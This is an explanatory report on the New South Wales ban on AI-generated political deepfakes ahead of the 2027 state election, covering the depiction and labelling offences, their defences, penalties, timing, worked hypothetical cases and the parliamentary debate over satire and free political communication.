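# The New South Wales ban on political deepfakes before the 2027 state election

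## What political deepfakes are and how New South Wales came to ban them

In March 2026 the parliament of the Australian state of New South Wales (NSW) added two criminal offences to its Electoral Act 2017 for election material made with artificial intelligence (AI). The depiction offence, section 189A, bans AI-generated material that shows a real person doing something they never did. The labelling offence, section 189B, bans realistic AI-generated people, events and places unless the material carries a statement that it is digitally generated. Both offences apply only in the weeks before polling day. The state election due in March 2027 (The Point, *Minns Government to cap election poster sizes*, 2026) will be the first general election under the new rules.

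The law is usually called a ban on political deepfakes. That name fits the depiction offence well enough but the labelling offence only loosely. For example, section 189B requires a label on an AI-made picture of an overcrowded hospital with nobody recognisable in it, although such a picture is not a deepfake by the ordinary definition.

### Deepfakes and cheapfakes

No definition of "deepfake" is in universal use, according to a 2024 literature review cited in *Political deepfakes and the new laws in NSW* (Roth and Gotsis, 2026). That paper, written for the NSW Parliamentary Research Service, defines a deepfake as AI-made digital content in which someone appears to say or do a thing that they never said or did. A deepfake is political if the person depicted is a politician or is expressing a view about a politician or a political issue. The person need not hold office, and the paper's examples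 include invented Taylor Swift fans supporting Donald Trump, and Bollywood actors who appeared to criticise Indian prime minister Narendra Modi before the country's 2024 election.

A cheapfake is misleading media made with ordinary editing and no AI, such as by pasting part of one photograph into another. Roth and Gotsis regard deepfakes as more sophisticated and convincing, but cheapfakes do not necessarily do less damage. A crude edit that confirms what people already believe may spread further than a polished fabrication. The distinction matters in NSW because the new offences apply only to material that AI has substantially generated or significantly altered.

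It can be hard to tell whether something is a deepfake. The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, which universities and private companies began compiling in 2023, held 2,201 political deepfakes when Roth and Gotsis searched it on 20 April 2026. They excluded another 135 entries because it was unclear whether the material was a deepfake or a cheapfake, and 13 more because they were genuine material falsely called a deepfake.

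There are several kinds of deepfake. A face swap puts a politician's face on another person's body. A lip-sync changes the politician's mouth movements to match a synthetic or doctored soundtrack. A voice clone copies only the voice and can speak any script. Full-body re-enactment applies an actor's posture and gestures to the politician's image. A chatbot persona answers questions, in speech or in writing, as if it were the politician. These chatbots are not always hostile. A British member of parliament set one up of himself in 2025, and a Czech village has a digital mayor. A chatbot that replied only in writing would probably fall outside the NSW offences, which cover pictures, video and sound.

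The technique used to make a deepfake is a poor guide to whether it is meant to deceive. In a 2025 paper summarised by Roth and Gotsis, Walker and colleagues sorted a sample of 70 political deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential election by how realistic they were and whether they flattered or attacked their subject. About 78% made no attempt to deceive and instead used humour, emotion or cultural reference, for instance by casting a politician as a superhero or the grim reaper. The potentially deceptive remainder was split between hostile deepfakes (11.6% of the sample) and flattering ones (10.1%). These percentages are a rough guide at best, because the sample is small, comes from a single contest, and was drawn from a database that includes only items its compilers judge to be socially or politically significant. Still, they suggest that a law against deepfakes in general would apply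 to a good deal of satire and fan art as well as frauds.

### Australian cases before the law

Australia had limited experience with political deepfakes before 2026. During the 2020 Queensland state election, a deepfake circulated in which the premier, Annastacia Palaszczuk, appeared to say the state had "massive debt" and "huge unemployment". A later one showed Peter Dutton, then leader of the federal opposition, dancing in support of nuclear power plants. Roth and Gotsis record a claim that both were satire because each was clearly marked as a deepfake.

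In September 2024, David Pocock, an independent senator, made his own deepfake videos of Dutton and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese. He published them to show how easily anyone could do the same and to call for a ban before the next federal election.

In January 2024 a television channel published a photograph of Georgie Purcell, a member of the Victorian Parliament, that it had altered to enlarge her breasts and make her clothing more revealing. Purcell said that this did not happen to her male colleagues, and that the message to young women was that even at the top of their field "your body is always up for grabs". The channel blamed AI for the alteration, but Adobe, which owns the editing program Photoshop, rejected that explanation. The picture is the only Australian item that Roth and Gotsis found in the incidents database, and if Adobe was right, it may be closer to a cheapfake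 than a deepfake.

On 11 March 2026, shortly before the bill, ABC News reported that foreign Facebook accounts were using an AI version of Pauline Hanson, the leader of the One Nation party, to manipulate Australians. Roth and Gotsis mention the report when discussing fake news channels that post political deepfakes to earn money from advertising or from social media companies' payments for engagement.

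None of the four earlier cases came from a NSW election. Two reportedly carried labels, Pocock's was a demonstration, and Purcell's had no electoral message. So when Parliament acted, there was little local evidence of deepfakes being passed off as real to win votes, and the case for the law rested more on overseas elections and on what might happen next. Public concern was high despite the limited evidence. Adobe surveyed 1,010 Australians in March 2025, shortly before a federal election. It found that 77% believed political deepfakes had increased over the previous three months, and 78% supported stricter rules on labelling AI-generated political content. The survey measured perceptions and was paid for by a software company with an interest in the subject, but it helps explain why a ban was politically easy.

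### What earlier law covered

Sexually explicit deepfakes were already a crime in NSW. In 2025 Parliament amended the Crimes Act 1900 so that anyone who produces one of a real person faces up to three years in jail. Everingham reports in *NSW criminalises sexually explicit deepfakes* that the same maximum applies to sharing such material or threatening to share it, and that the offences also cover sexually explicit AI-generated audio. Politicians have the same protection as anyone else. But Roth and Gotsis point out that publishing a merely sexualised image is not an offence under these provisions, so a picture like Purcell's would apparently fall outside them even if a NSW channel broadcast it today.

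The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's federal regulator for online safety, can order the removal of sexual images shared without consent, cyber abuse such as threats of violence, and illegal or restricted content such as child abuse material. These powers do not cover a fabricated speech about state debt, so social media platforms decided whether to remove deepfakes of that kind.

A politician could also sue, most plausibly for defamation and perhaps for passing off or breach of copyright. Ray, writing in the *UNSW Law Journal* in 2021, identified the time and cost of a defamation action as an obstacle. Time is probably the worse problem in a campaign of a few weeks, because a judgment after polling day cannot restore lost votes. Defamation law also protects only reputations, so it would not help against a deepfake that glorifies a candidate, or one that shows an invented riot or a fictitious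 nurse, where no real person has a reputation to defend.

The New South Wales Electoral Act already required campaign material to carry the name and address of the person responsible for it, but did not require the material to be true. Only South Australia and the Australian Capital Territory have truth in political advertising laws, which prohibit materially misleading statements of fact in election advertising. South Australia also added a specific deepfake offence in 2024.

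The federal government also tried to legislate. In November 2024 it introduced the *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Electoral Communications) Bill 2024*, which would have prohibited materially misleading electoral matter, including deepfakes, and required a statement on matter created or modified with digital technology. The House never debated the bill, and it lapsed when the parliament dissolved in March 2025. It would not have applied to NSW state elections, because it amended the statutes for federal elections and referendums. In November 2025 Pocock introduced his own bill, which would let people complain about the unauthorised use of their face or voice in any setting, not just elections. It had not been debated by 21 April 2026.

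### From the committee report to Act No 6

The NSW Act grew out of the routine review that a parliamentary committee conducts after each state election. On 31 October 2024, the Joint Standing Committee on Electoral Matters announced in *Committee makes recommendations to improve NSW state elections* (2024) that it had finished its report on the 2023 election, with 26 recommendations and five findings.

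None of the committee's 26 recommendations, listed with replies in the NSW Government's *Government response*, proposed a deepfake ban. The nearest was number 25, which asked the government to consider strengthening the Electoral Commission's capacity to act against misinformation and disinformation about electoral processes. The government accepted it, but referred in its reply to education, information programs and "appropriate measures". It promised a bill for 19 of the other recommendations but not for this one. The committee's report therefore explains why there was an electoral bill in 2026, but not why the bill covered deepfakes. The ban was more likely modelled on South Australia's similar offences, which the government mentioned when it introduced the bill.

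According to NSW Parliament's official record, *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Elections) Bill 2026* (2026), Jenny Aitchison introduced the bill for the Labor government in the Legislative Assembly, the lower house, on 17 March 2026. The Assembly debated, amended and passed it on 25 March. The Legislative Council, the upper house, took it through every stage in a single sitting on 26 March, nine days after its introduction, and passed it without amendment, although the opposition had proposed changes there too. The bill received assent on 7 April 2026 and became Act No 6 of that year.

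Procedural fights largely dominated the week in which the Council passed the election bill, according to The House in Review, a weekly digest of upper house business. The Council twice suspended Penny Sharpe, the Leader of the Government there, over documents that the government had failed to produce. The digest includes the election bill in a list of two bills passed.

A member skimming the papers would not have seen at once that the bill created a new kind of speech offence. NSW Parliament's explanatory note opens with the bill's objects, which are to facilitate the 2027 election, to carry out the response to the committee, and to make further provision about party registration, administration, disclosures "and other matters". Deepfakes, which presumably fall under "other matters", appear several pages later as item 81 of the first of four schedules.

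In NSW Parliament's text of the bill as it left the Assembly, the deepfake item takes up about two of roughly 38 pages. The bill makes around a hundred other changes to the Electoral Act alone. Parties may no longer put the word "Independent" in their names. Voters who cannot get into a voting centre because of illness, disability or advanced pregnancy may vote outside it. Other items deal with mobile voting in prisons, photographs inside voting centres, and logos on handwritten ballot papers. The remaining schedules change the rules on campaign funding, the anti-corruption commission's access to the electoral roll, and local government. A few of the funding provisions start on separate dates, but the deepfake offences commenced on assent, on 7 April 2026.

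The Act passed in March 2026, though some accounts date the ban to May. The mistake probably comes from an article published that month in the trade publication Biometric Update, *NSW criminalizes political deepfakes ahead of 2027 elections*. A reader who saw only the headline could take it for news of a vote, but the article itself correctly gives March. The paper by Roth and Gotsis prompted the article. That paper is dated April 2026 and includes figures as late as 21 April, two weeks after assent.

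The paper is the most convenient single guide to the law and its background, but members of Parliament did not have it when they voted on the bill in March. The Parliamentary Research Service offers it to members as impartial analysis, with a disclaimer that it is not professional legal opinion.

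## What the two offences prohibit

Sections 189A and 189B share most of their wording. In the text that NSW Parliament passed, each begins with the rule that a person must not, during the regulated period, "print, publish, distribute or publicly display" a certain kind of AI-generated election material. The depiction offence bans the material it covers unless there is written consent, while the labelling offence only requires a label.

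Anyone can commit either offence, including a voter with no connection to a party, whether or not anyone paid for the material. Section 188, an older offence in the same Act, applies only to paid advertisements on the internet and has an exception for matter that forms part of a general commentary on a website. The new sections have no exception for general commentary, news reporting or satire.

### The conduct and the material

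Making a political deepfake is not an offence under either section. A person could generate a video of the premier and keep it on a laptop until after polling day. The law on sexually explicit deepfakes is stricter because producing one is a crime in itself.

The election offences begin when someone circulates the material. NSW Parliament's *Electoral Act 2017 No 66* (2017), to which the 2026 Act added the new sections, defines only one of the four verbs. To publicly display something is to exhibit it or post it up in a public place or within view of one. The other three presumably have their ordinary meanings. Uploading a video to a public page is surely publishing it, but sending it to one friend is harder to classify because neither section sets a minimum audience.

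The offences apply only to electoral material, which means anything on paper or in electronic form that contains electoral matter. Content is electoral matter if it is capable of affecting an election result or influencing how someone votes, whatever its maker intended. Candidates' names, photographs and printed likenesses qualify automatically. Almost any deepfake of a candidate would therefore count, and so could one of a federal minister or a pop star if it might sway a state voter. Except in two administrative sections, the Act defines an election as a poll for the Legislative Assembly or the Legislative Council, which includes by-elections but excludes local council and federal elections.

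Electoral material is "digitally generated" if it contains pictures, video or sound "generated substantially, or modified or altered significantly, by artificial intelligence". Parliament did not define artificial intelligence, "substantially" or "significantly". A video made entirely from a text prompt clearly qualifies, but a photograph that a phone has automatically sharpened probably does not. Disputes are more likely over cases in between, such as a genuine photograph in which an AI tool has replaced the background or removed a bystander.

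The definition covers material that *contains* such content, so a five-second AI clip could bring a whole advertisement within it even if the rest is ordinary footage. A speech that a chatbot wrote and a human candidate read aloud falls outside the definition because it contains no AI-generated sound. The prosecution would also have to prove that AI was used. The dispute over whether AI altered the Purcell photograph suggests that this will not always be easy.

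Cartoons and animated drawings are exempt. The exemption must cover AI-generated cartoons, because hand-drawn ones would not meet the definition anyway. An AI picture of the premier in the style of a newspaper cartoon is therefore exempt under both sections. A photorealistic picture that makes the same joke is not a cartoon in the ordinary sense. Lifelike computer animation is somewhere between the two, and the Act contains no guidance on how to classify it.

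### Showing a real person doing something they did not do

The depiction offence applies only to material that contains a "simulated person". Material contains one if it purports to depict a particular real person, or if the likeness is so close that a reasonable person would consider it likely to depict them. A caption could satisfy the first test even if the likeness is poor.

Both tests depend on whether the person is identifiable, not on whether viewers would believe the depiction is real. The premier is still recognisable in a photorealistic image of the premier riding a dragon, so an obvious fantasy can contain a simulated person. A court might narrow the first test by reading "purports" as a claim to be genuine, but the second test would remain.

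According to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Deepfake Image and Audio-Based Intimate Image Offences in New South Wales*, the 2025 amendments to the Crimes Act already defined a "simulated person" in similar terms for the law on sexual images. Whether viewers think a sexual image is real hardly matters, because the person depicted is humiliated either way. Viewers' belief matters a great deal in an election, but section 189A has no separate test of realism.

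The simulated person must also be "performing an act" that the real person did not perform. Parliament did not define "act", but it very likely includes speaking, so the offence would cover a cloned voice in a fake phone message. A court would have to confirm this. The Act's definition of "depiction" includes a purely audio depiction, and a voice recording could show a politician doing little apart from speaking. The government's speech introducing the bill, quoted by Roth and Gotsis, also referred to deepfakes that misled the public into believing a person "said or did" something they did not. The argument against this reading is that the usual definitions of a deepfake refer to things a person did or said, whereas the offence mentions only acts, and courts are often reluctant to stretch the words of a criminal offence.

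A change in appearance alone is less likely to count. If an AI tool makes a candidate in a genuine photograph look older, heavier or less dressed, the candidate is not performing any new act. A picture like Purcell's might therefore fall outside the depiction offence, apart from the doubt about whether AI altered it.

The offence also doesn't cover AI re-enactments of real events. If a minister signed a contract in private, for example, an AI-generated video of the signing would fall outside the offence because it shows something the minister did. It is less clear whether the offence covers real words in a false setting, such as AI footage of a minister saying in a pub what they actually said in Parliament.

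### The label

The labelling offence covers a "digitally created" person, event or place if a reasonable person would take it for a real one. The material does not have to show a recognisable real individual or be false in any other way.

Such material must contain a statement that it is digitally generated electoral material. A picture needs a written statement, and a sound recording needs a spoken one. A video needs both, even if most people watch it with the sound off.

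Regulations may prescribe how the statement must appear. Without them, the Act sets no minimum size, duration or position. Section 186 requires the name and address on campaign material to be legible, and section 187 requires "visible, legible characters" on electronic billboards. Section 189B does not expressly require legibility, although a court could reasonably hold that a caption too small to read is not a statement.

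The material itself must contain the statement, so a social media platform's tag beside a video or a disclosure in the text of the post may not satisfy the section. It is also unclear whether "made with AI" would be close enough to the statutory phrase, so a cautious campaign would copy the words of the Act.

### Maximum penalties

New South Wales expresses fines in penalty units, which are worth $110 each.

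| Offender | Depiction offence (section 189A) | Labelling offence (section 189B) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual | 60 penalty units ($6,600), six months' imprisonment, or both | 20 penalty units ($2,200), six months' imprisonment, or both |
| Company or other body | 300 penalty units ($33,000) | 100 penalty units ($11,000) |

The fines for a banned depiction are the same as those for the existing offence of distributing electoral material that breaks the Act's rules, such as a how-to-vote card with unlawful directions. The 2026 Act also tripled the fines for that offence. The penalty for a missing label is the same as for the existing offence of leaving the responsible person's name and address off campaign material. Nobody can prosecute any of these offences without the Electoral Commission's consent.

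### Defences in the new sections

Written consent from the person depicted is a defence to the depiction offence, but the defendant has to establish it. Consent is ineffective if the person is under 17 or has a cognitive impairment as defined in the state's mental health legislation, or if someone obtained it by duress or deception. Consent is no defence to the labelling offence, so a candidate who agrees to appear in an AI-generated video may still have to label it.

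The other defence, available under both sections, protects people who only pass material on. The defendant must have taken no part in determining the content, and must show that they "could not reasonably be expected to have known" that the material broke the rule. A printer, a broadcaster or a social media company could rely on this defence at first, but it would weaken once somebody told them the material was fake, because they could then reasonably be expected to know.

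Parliament rejected a further defence that the opposition proposed. Neither section requires the prosecution to prove that the defendant meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone was deceived.

### The older defences in section 190

Deception may still be relevant to the new offences through section 190 of the Electoral Act, which provides defences to all the offences in the subdivision covering the regulated period. Parliament inserted the new offences into that subdivision, directly after section 189, and the 2026 Act does not amend section 190. The wording discussed here is from the 2017 text, but AustLII's *Electoral Act 2017* (2017), which lists the Act's provisions as they stood on 9 October 2024, still has "Defences and exceptions" in the same place.

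A defendant can rely on section 190 if the breach was not material. A second defence applies if the breach "was not intended, or was not likely, to mislead an elector" in relation to casting a vote. A third applies if the defendant did not know they were breaking the provision and took all reasonable steps to remedy the breach when they found out.

The second defence is the important one for satire and labelled deepfakes, but several things about it are uncertain. The prosecution could argue that the new sections have their own defences and that Parliament meant those to be complete. This argument is not very strong, because two other sections in the same subdivision have their own exceptions and operate alongside section 190 without any apparent difficulty. Section 188 has an exception for website commentary, and section 185, which bans writing electoral matter on property, has one for owners.

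It is also unclear how much a defendant has to show. Read literally, the word "or" means that either an innocent intention or a low likelihood of misleading would be enough. A satirist who fooled thousands of people without meaning to could then avoid liability, as could someone who tried to deceive people with an unconvincing deepfake. A court might prefer to require the defendant to show both.

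The phrase about casting a vote is the hardest to interpret. It could cover deciding whom to support, or only filling in the ballot paper. In *Evans v Crichton-Browne* (1981), the High Court gave similar words in federal electoral law the narrower meaning. If the same reading applied here, a fake confession by a party leader would not mislead anyone in the relevant way, because voters would still know how to complete their ballots. The defence would then cover nearly every political deepfake, and the depiction offence would prohibit almost nothing. A court would have good reason to avoid that result. It could point to the Act's definition of electoral matter, which uses nearly the same phrase about influencing voters and plainly includes persuasion.

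Section 190 also contains exceptions that predate deepfakes. The subdivision does not prohibit projecting electoral matter onto a screen in a theatre or public hall that has planning consent as a place of public entertainment. Posters inside a room being used for a candidate's meeting are also exempt. Taken literally, these exceptions would let a party show an unlabelled deepfake at a cinema but not post it online.

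### What the government changed before the bill passed

The labelling offence was originally much broader. In the bill that NSW Parliament received on 17 March 2026, section 189B required a label on all digitally generated electoral material, even if nobody would take it as real. An AI-generated abstract background on a leaflet or AI-composed music in a radio advertisement would have needed one. On 25 March the government's amendments limited the offence to depictions of people, events and places that a reasonable person would think are real.

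The explanatory note still describes the original version of the bill, so anyone who relies on it will wrongly conclude that all AI-assisted campaign material needs a label.

The depiction offence received no such amendment. Its central prohibition, defences and penalties are the same in both versions of the bill. A prosecutor could argue that Parliament deliberately left a test of realism out of section 189A, because it wrote one into section 189B.

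The amendments also let the government exclude further kinds of material by regulation, based on the type of material or how it was generated. An exclusion would apply to both offences, because section 189B uses the definition of digitally generated electoral material in section 189A. The government said on 25 March that it did not intend to prescribe any exclusions at that time, but thought the power prudent because AI was developing so quickly.

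A government could abuse this power by exempting a style of advertisement that its own party was about to use. The amendments therefore limit when the minister can recommend new exclusions. For the 2027 election, the minister cannot recommend any from 1 October 2026 until polling day. For a by-election, the bar runs from the issue of the writ, the document that formally authorises an election, until polling day.

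The restriction applies to the minister's recommendation, so the Governor could apparently still make a regulation in October that the minister had recommended in September. It also applies only to exclusions, so the government can still make rules about the form of the label, even during the campaign.

### The regulated period in 2027

The bill uses the term "regulated period", which Roth and Gotsis call the "election period", without defining it. Under section 4 of the Electoral Act, this period runs from the day the writ is issued until 6 pm on election day, or until 6 pm on the later day if officials adjourn the voting.

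A NSW election normally falls on the fourth Saturday in March, which in 2027 is 27 March, the Saturday of the Easter weekend. The NSW Government announced plans to recommend dissolving the Legislative Assembly early to avoid the clash, which would move polling day to 13 March. The state constitution lets the Governor dissolve the Assembly up to two months early if an election would otherwise fall on a public holiday.

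The start of the regulated period depends on when the writs are issued. If the Governor dissolves the Assembly early, the writs must follow within four clear days of the proclamation being published in the official gazette. The 2026 Act does not fix a date for the writs, but it provides for nominations to open on Monday 15 February 2027. In 2023, according to IndyNR's *There's an election in the wind*, nominations opened on 27 February and the writs followed a week later, on 6 March, for an election on 25 March. The same intervals would put the 2027 writs on Monday 22 February, counting either forward from nominations or back from polling day. This is an inference, and an earlier dissolution could make the period longer.

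| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1 October 2026 | Bar on recommending new exclusions begins |
| 15 February 2027 | Nominations open |
| About 22 February 2027 | Writs issue and the two offences begin to apply |
| About 6 March 2027 | Early voting opens, if it follows the 2023 pattern |
| 13 March 2027, 6 pm | Voting closes and the offences cease to apply |

On these dates the offences would apply for 20 days, including the first and last. That period would cover early voting but not most of the campaign. The cap on campaign spending, by comparison, applies from 1 October 2026, more than five months before polling day. Someone who published a deepfake of the premier in January 2027 and took it down that month would break neither section.

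### Cases with a fairly clear answer

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 an anonymous account posts a realistic AI video in which the premier admits to taking a bribe. This is the clearest example of the depiction offence, if speaking counts as an act. The premier is recognisable, never made the confession and did not consent. The person who made and posted the video cannot use the defence for people who only pass material on. Section 190 should not help someone who set out to deceive voters either, unless a court adopts the narrow reading of "casting" a vote. If the video has no label, it would probably also breach section 189B.

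A party might publish an AI-generated picture of invented patients lying in a crowded hospital corridor. The depiction offence would not apply because the picture does not simulate a real person. The labelling offence would apply if a reasonable person would think the patients or the corridor were real. A written label would make the picture lawful under both sections, even if it misrepresents conditions in the state's hospitals.

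Neither offence applies if a campaign worker makes a cheapfake with ordinary editing software and no AI, for example by slowing down genuine footage so that the premier sounds drunk, or by cutting an answer short so that its meaning is reversed. But many editing programs now contain AI functions, so whether the edit was a crime could depend on which tool the worker used within the same program.

*A voter who reshares the fake confession* publicly is probably publishing or distributing it, and the offence has no exemption for private citizens. The voter did not determine the content, so the case depends on whether they could reasonably be expected to have known that it was fake. They would have a good defence if they shared the video within minutes of its appearance, but a weaker one if news outlets had already debunked it. A voter who added the comment "obviously fake" would lose this defence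 and would have to argue under section 190 that the post was neither intended nor likely to mislead.

### Cases that a court would have to decide

*The same confession with a label.* Suppose the video of the premier carries a written and a spoken statement that it is digitally generated. The statement satisfies section 189B but is no defence under section 189A, which bans the depiction with or without a label. The publisher would have to rely on section 190 and argue that nobody was likely to be misled. A banner across the whole video would support that argument much better than a brief caption at the end.

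*Obvious satire.* A photorealistic AI video shows the premier tap-dancing on a pile of public money. Nobody believes it, but every element of the depiction offence is present because the premier is recognisable and did not dance, and the video looks like film rather than a cartoon. Whether it needs a label is also uncertain, since viewers will know that the event is invented but may still take the dancer for an actual person. Section 190 looks like a strong defence, if it applies at all, but the satirist would have to establish it and might decide not to take the risk.

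The same problem arises for a journalist who shows a deepfake to expose it, and for anyone who repeats David Pocock's demonstration with NSW politicians. Both publish the banned depiction for an honest reason and depend on section 190.

A candidate might record a speech in English and use AI to produce a Mandarin version with matching lip movements. The video probably shows an act the candidate did not perform, because they never gave the speech in Mandarin, but their written consent is a complete defence to the depiction offence. It is less clear whether the video needs a label, because the candidate and most of the footage are real. A court would have to decide whether the altered version depicts a "digitally created" person or event, so labelling it would be the safe course.

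A community group that translated the premier's speech in this way without asking would not have written consent, and accurate translation is not a listed defence. The group would have to argue that the breach was immaterial or unlikely to mislead, which seems right if the translation is faithful. The same would apply to a news broadcaster that dubbed an interview with a cloned voice.

Section 189A may cover deepfakes of dead people, because it refers to a "real person" without saying that the person must be living. A party might, for example, use AI to show a dead former premier endorsing its candidate. If the section covers the dead, the party has almost no lawful way to publish the video without relying on section 190, because consent must come from the person depicted and the Act does not let the family or estate give it. Written consent given before death might count. If the section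 does not cover the dead, the party could publish the video with a label. The ordinary meaning of "real" favours covering the dead, since the opposite of a real person is an invented one, but the consent rules seem to assume that the person depicted is alive.

*A video posted before the writ and left online.* An account uploads the fake confession on 20 February 2027, two days before the regulated period is likely to start, and does nothing more. Thousands of people watch it in March. Liability depends on whether publishing ends with the upload or continues for as long as the video is available.

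The account holder has a good textual argument that leaving the video up is not an offence. Section 184, on posters, covers a person who displays a poster or permits its display, and section 188, on paid internet advertisements, also covers a person who permits publication. Section 189A does not mention permitting. "Publicly display" refers to public places, so it does not obviously cover a web page. However, a court could say that a person who keeps a video on a public page is still publishing it, and that the offence would be easy to evade if uploading a video just before the writs were issued were lawful. Anyone who reposted the video after 22 February would not have this argument, because reposting would be a new publication within the regulated period.

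## The arguments in Parliament for and against the offences

Satire was already in dispute when Parliament debated the bill. Roth and Gotsis record that most of the debate about the two offences concerned the implied freedom of political communication. The High Court can strike down a law under this freedom if it restricts political speech without adequate justification. The opposition argued that the offences would breach the freedom, and proposed another defence. The government replied that the offences were narrow enough.

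### The government's case

Jenny Aitchison, the minister in charge of the bill in the Legislative Assembly, said on 17 March 2026 that the offences would protect NSW elections from AI misinformation. She said such misinformation could "manipulate public opinion or unfairly target specific groups of voters" and so undermine the fairness of the whole election. She also said that everyone had seen deepfakes mislead the public about what a politician or other public figure had said or done, and that South Australia had already introduced similar offences.

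The depiction offence only partly fits the argument that voters need protection from deception. Suppose a candidate agrees in writing to appear in an AI-generated video that shows them carrying a child out of floodwater. The video could deceive thousands of voters, but the candidate's consent is a complete defence under section 189A. The labelling offence covers this case by requiring a statement that the video is digitally generated. Section 189A also bans a hostile deepfake that carries a prominent label, even though fewer voters are likely to believe it. That ban is easier to justify as protection for the person depicted than as protection for voters.

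The offences do not directly address the argument about targeting. Someone who sends a fake video to a single language community commits the same offence as someone who broadcasts it across the state. Targeting could still be a reason to legislate, because rival campaigns and journalists may never see a video that only a small group receives, and so cannot correct it. The offences also do not cover written AI misinformation, or any misinformation made without AI, which is why some critics want a wider law.

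South Australia is a good precedent for the central prohibition. Its section 115B, added in 2024, also bans material that shows a simulated person doing something the real person never did, and Roth and Gotsis describe its defences as similar. But it applies to advertisements with content calculated to affect an election result, while the NSW offences cover any electoral material, including an unpaid post by a private citizen. The maximum penalty in South Australia is a fine of $5,000 for an individual or $10,000 for a company, whereas an individual in NSW can be jailed for up to six months. The South Australian offence also adds to a general law against misleading election advertising, and NSW has no such law.

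When the NSW Assembly debated the ban, nobody had yet been able to assess how the South Australian offence worked in practice, because that state had held its first general election since the 2024 amendments only the weekend before. The precedent showed that another Australian parliament had accepted a ban of this kind, but not that the ban was effective or that satirists could tolerate it.

### Support from Labor and the Greens

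Nathan Hagarty, a Labor backbencher, told NSW Parliament on 25 March that realistic AI images were "an emerging threat to the integrity of our electoral system". He recalled that a few years earlier AI could not reliably draw a hand with five recognisable fingers, and he welcomed legislation that tried to keep up with the technology or even get ahead of it. He also said it would be foolish to ignore the harm that AI had done to voters in other jurisdictions, though he did not name any.

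Hagarty's argument is essentially precautionary. It has some force, because Parliament cannot repair an election after a deepfake has influenced it, and the next state election was only a year away. But it does not by itself show how broad an offence should be. A narrower ban on realistic fabrications that are likely to mislead voters would also have been in place before the election.

The offences seem to have played a small part in the wider debate. In the same speech, Hagarty discussed AI in half a paragraph, between remarks on the failure of electronic voting and the disclosure of political donations. He mentioned the recent South Australian election only to say that few One Nation voters there knew how much of the party's money came from billionaires.

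Kobi Shetty, the Greens' spokesperson for democracy, led for the party in the Assembly and also raised AI-generated electoral material. Labor has no majority in the upper house, so John Graham, the minister in charge of the bill there, needed support from outside the party. Cate Faehrmann of the Greens supported the bill in a speech on 26 March. She called the rules on AI material "absolutely warranted" and thanked Graham for consulting collegially on the bill.

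However, Faehrmann described those rules inaccurately. She treated two offences as one, describing a new offence of distributing digitally generated electoral material without a statement saying so, which she said was about portraying an event or action that did not occur. A label avoids the labelling offence but is not a defence to the depiction offence. Her description of the label also fits the bill as introduced, which NSW Parliament's explanatory note summarises, better than the narrower version the Assembly had passed the day before.

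It is therefore unclear whether the Greens meant to support a ban on labelled deepfakes or mainly a duty to label them. Faehrmann did not mention satire or the opposition's proposed defence. Her stated doubt about the bill was that prison governors' power to refuse visits by mobile voting centres on security grounds might need oversight.

### The opposition's proposed defence

Alister Henskens, a Liberal member of the Assembly, put the opposition's case on 25 March. The opposition argued that the offences would breach the implied freedom. It also moved amendments that would have kept the offences but added a defence of substantial truth or fair comment.

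Both phrases are familiar from defamation law. A statement is substantially true if it is accurate in substance, even if some of the details are wrong. Fair comment protects an opinion on a matter of public interest if the audience can recognise it as an opinion and it is based on true facts. Courts apply these ideas mostly to words, and it is not obvious how they would apply to an AI-generated video.

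Suppose a minister has admitted to an inquiry that they met a property developer in a restaurant and promised to help with a rezoning. No camera recorded the meeting, so a small party uses AI to re-enact it from the inquiry's transcript. The promise is accurate, but the software adds a handshake that never happened and the script shortens the conversation. The current law allows the accurate parts because the minister really did those things. A prosecutor could still rely on the handshake or the altered words, and the party would have to argue under section 190 that the breach was immaterial or unlikely to mislead anyone about their vote. The opposition's defence would have let the party argue more directly that the video was true in substance.

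Suppose the treasurer has cut a hospital's budget, and a comedian publishes a photorealistic AI video of the treasurer feeding banknotes into a shredder at the hospital entrance. The treasurer never did this, so the video meets the terms of the depiction offence. The defence of fair comment would probably protect the comedian, because viewers would recognise the scene as a criticism of a real budget cut. The defence would be much weaker if there had been no cut, since the comment would have no factual basis. It would also apply poorly to a video that made the treasurer look silly without commenting on anything in particular.

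It is unclear what would have to be true for the defence to apply. If the act shown on screen must have happened, the defence adds very little, because the depiction offence applies only to acts that did not happen. If only the video's general message must be true, the defence could protect serious deception. For example, a rival party might fabricate footage of the treasurer saying "I don't care whether patients die" and argue that this accurately summed up the treasurer's policies.

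A court could avoid both results by asking what an ordinary viewer would take the video to mean, as courts do in defamation cases. Viewers of the restaurant scene would conclude that the minister had made the promise, which is true. They would understand the shredder as an attack on the budget. But they would take the fake quotation as evidence that the treasurer had said those words, which is false, and the defence would fail. With this test, the opposition's proposal would have separated these cases fairly well. However, meaning is often disputed in defamation cases, and a campaign could not be sure how a court would interpret a video before publishing it.

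The argument for the defence is considerably weaker if the defence was also meant to excuse a missing label. Someone who re-enacts a real meeting loses little by labelling the pictures as artificial. Without a label, viewers might mistake the re-enactment for real footage and treat it as stronger evidence than it is.

The government opposed Henskens's amendments and they failed. NSW Parliament's record of the bill lists them as c2026-101A, alongside six sets of government amendments for the Assembly. In the bill as the Assembly passed it, the only defences in the new sections are consent and a defence for people who pass material on without good reason to know that it breaks the rules. The opposition prepared another set of amendments for the Legislative Council, which the record lists only by its number, c2026-104A. That set may have proposed the defence again or dealt with another part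 of the long bill. The Council made no amendments.

### The government's answer on satire

Aitchison told the Assembly on 25 March that rules on electoral material had to be "carefully limited and proportionate". She said they should not suppress "robust political debate, satire, parody or legitimate opinion" or deter lawful political communication, and that the bill met these requirements.

The text only partly supports her. Neither section mentions satire, parody or opinion. The exemption for cartoons and animated drawings depends on a picture's style rather than its purpose, so the comedian could safely publish the shredder scene as an animated drawing but not as a lifelike video.

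Walker and colleagues classified a sample of 70 American deepfakes and found that 34.8% attacked a politician without trying to deceive anyone, while 11.6% were hostile and could deceive. Roth and Gotsis note that people often describe the first kind as political satire. The proportions in a NSW campaign may be quite different, and some of the American items may have been cartoons. But if the mix were similar, the depiction offence, as worded, would cover more satirical attacks than deceptive ones.

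The government's best answer is the section 190 defence for material that was not intended, or not likely, to mislead. If the words of that defence carry their ordinary meaning, it should protect most obvious satire from conviction. The Electoral Commissioner must also consent to any prosecution, and would have little reason to approve one over a joke that nobody believed.

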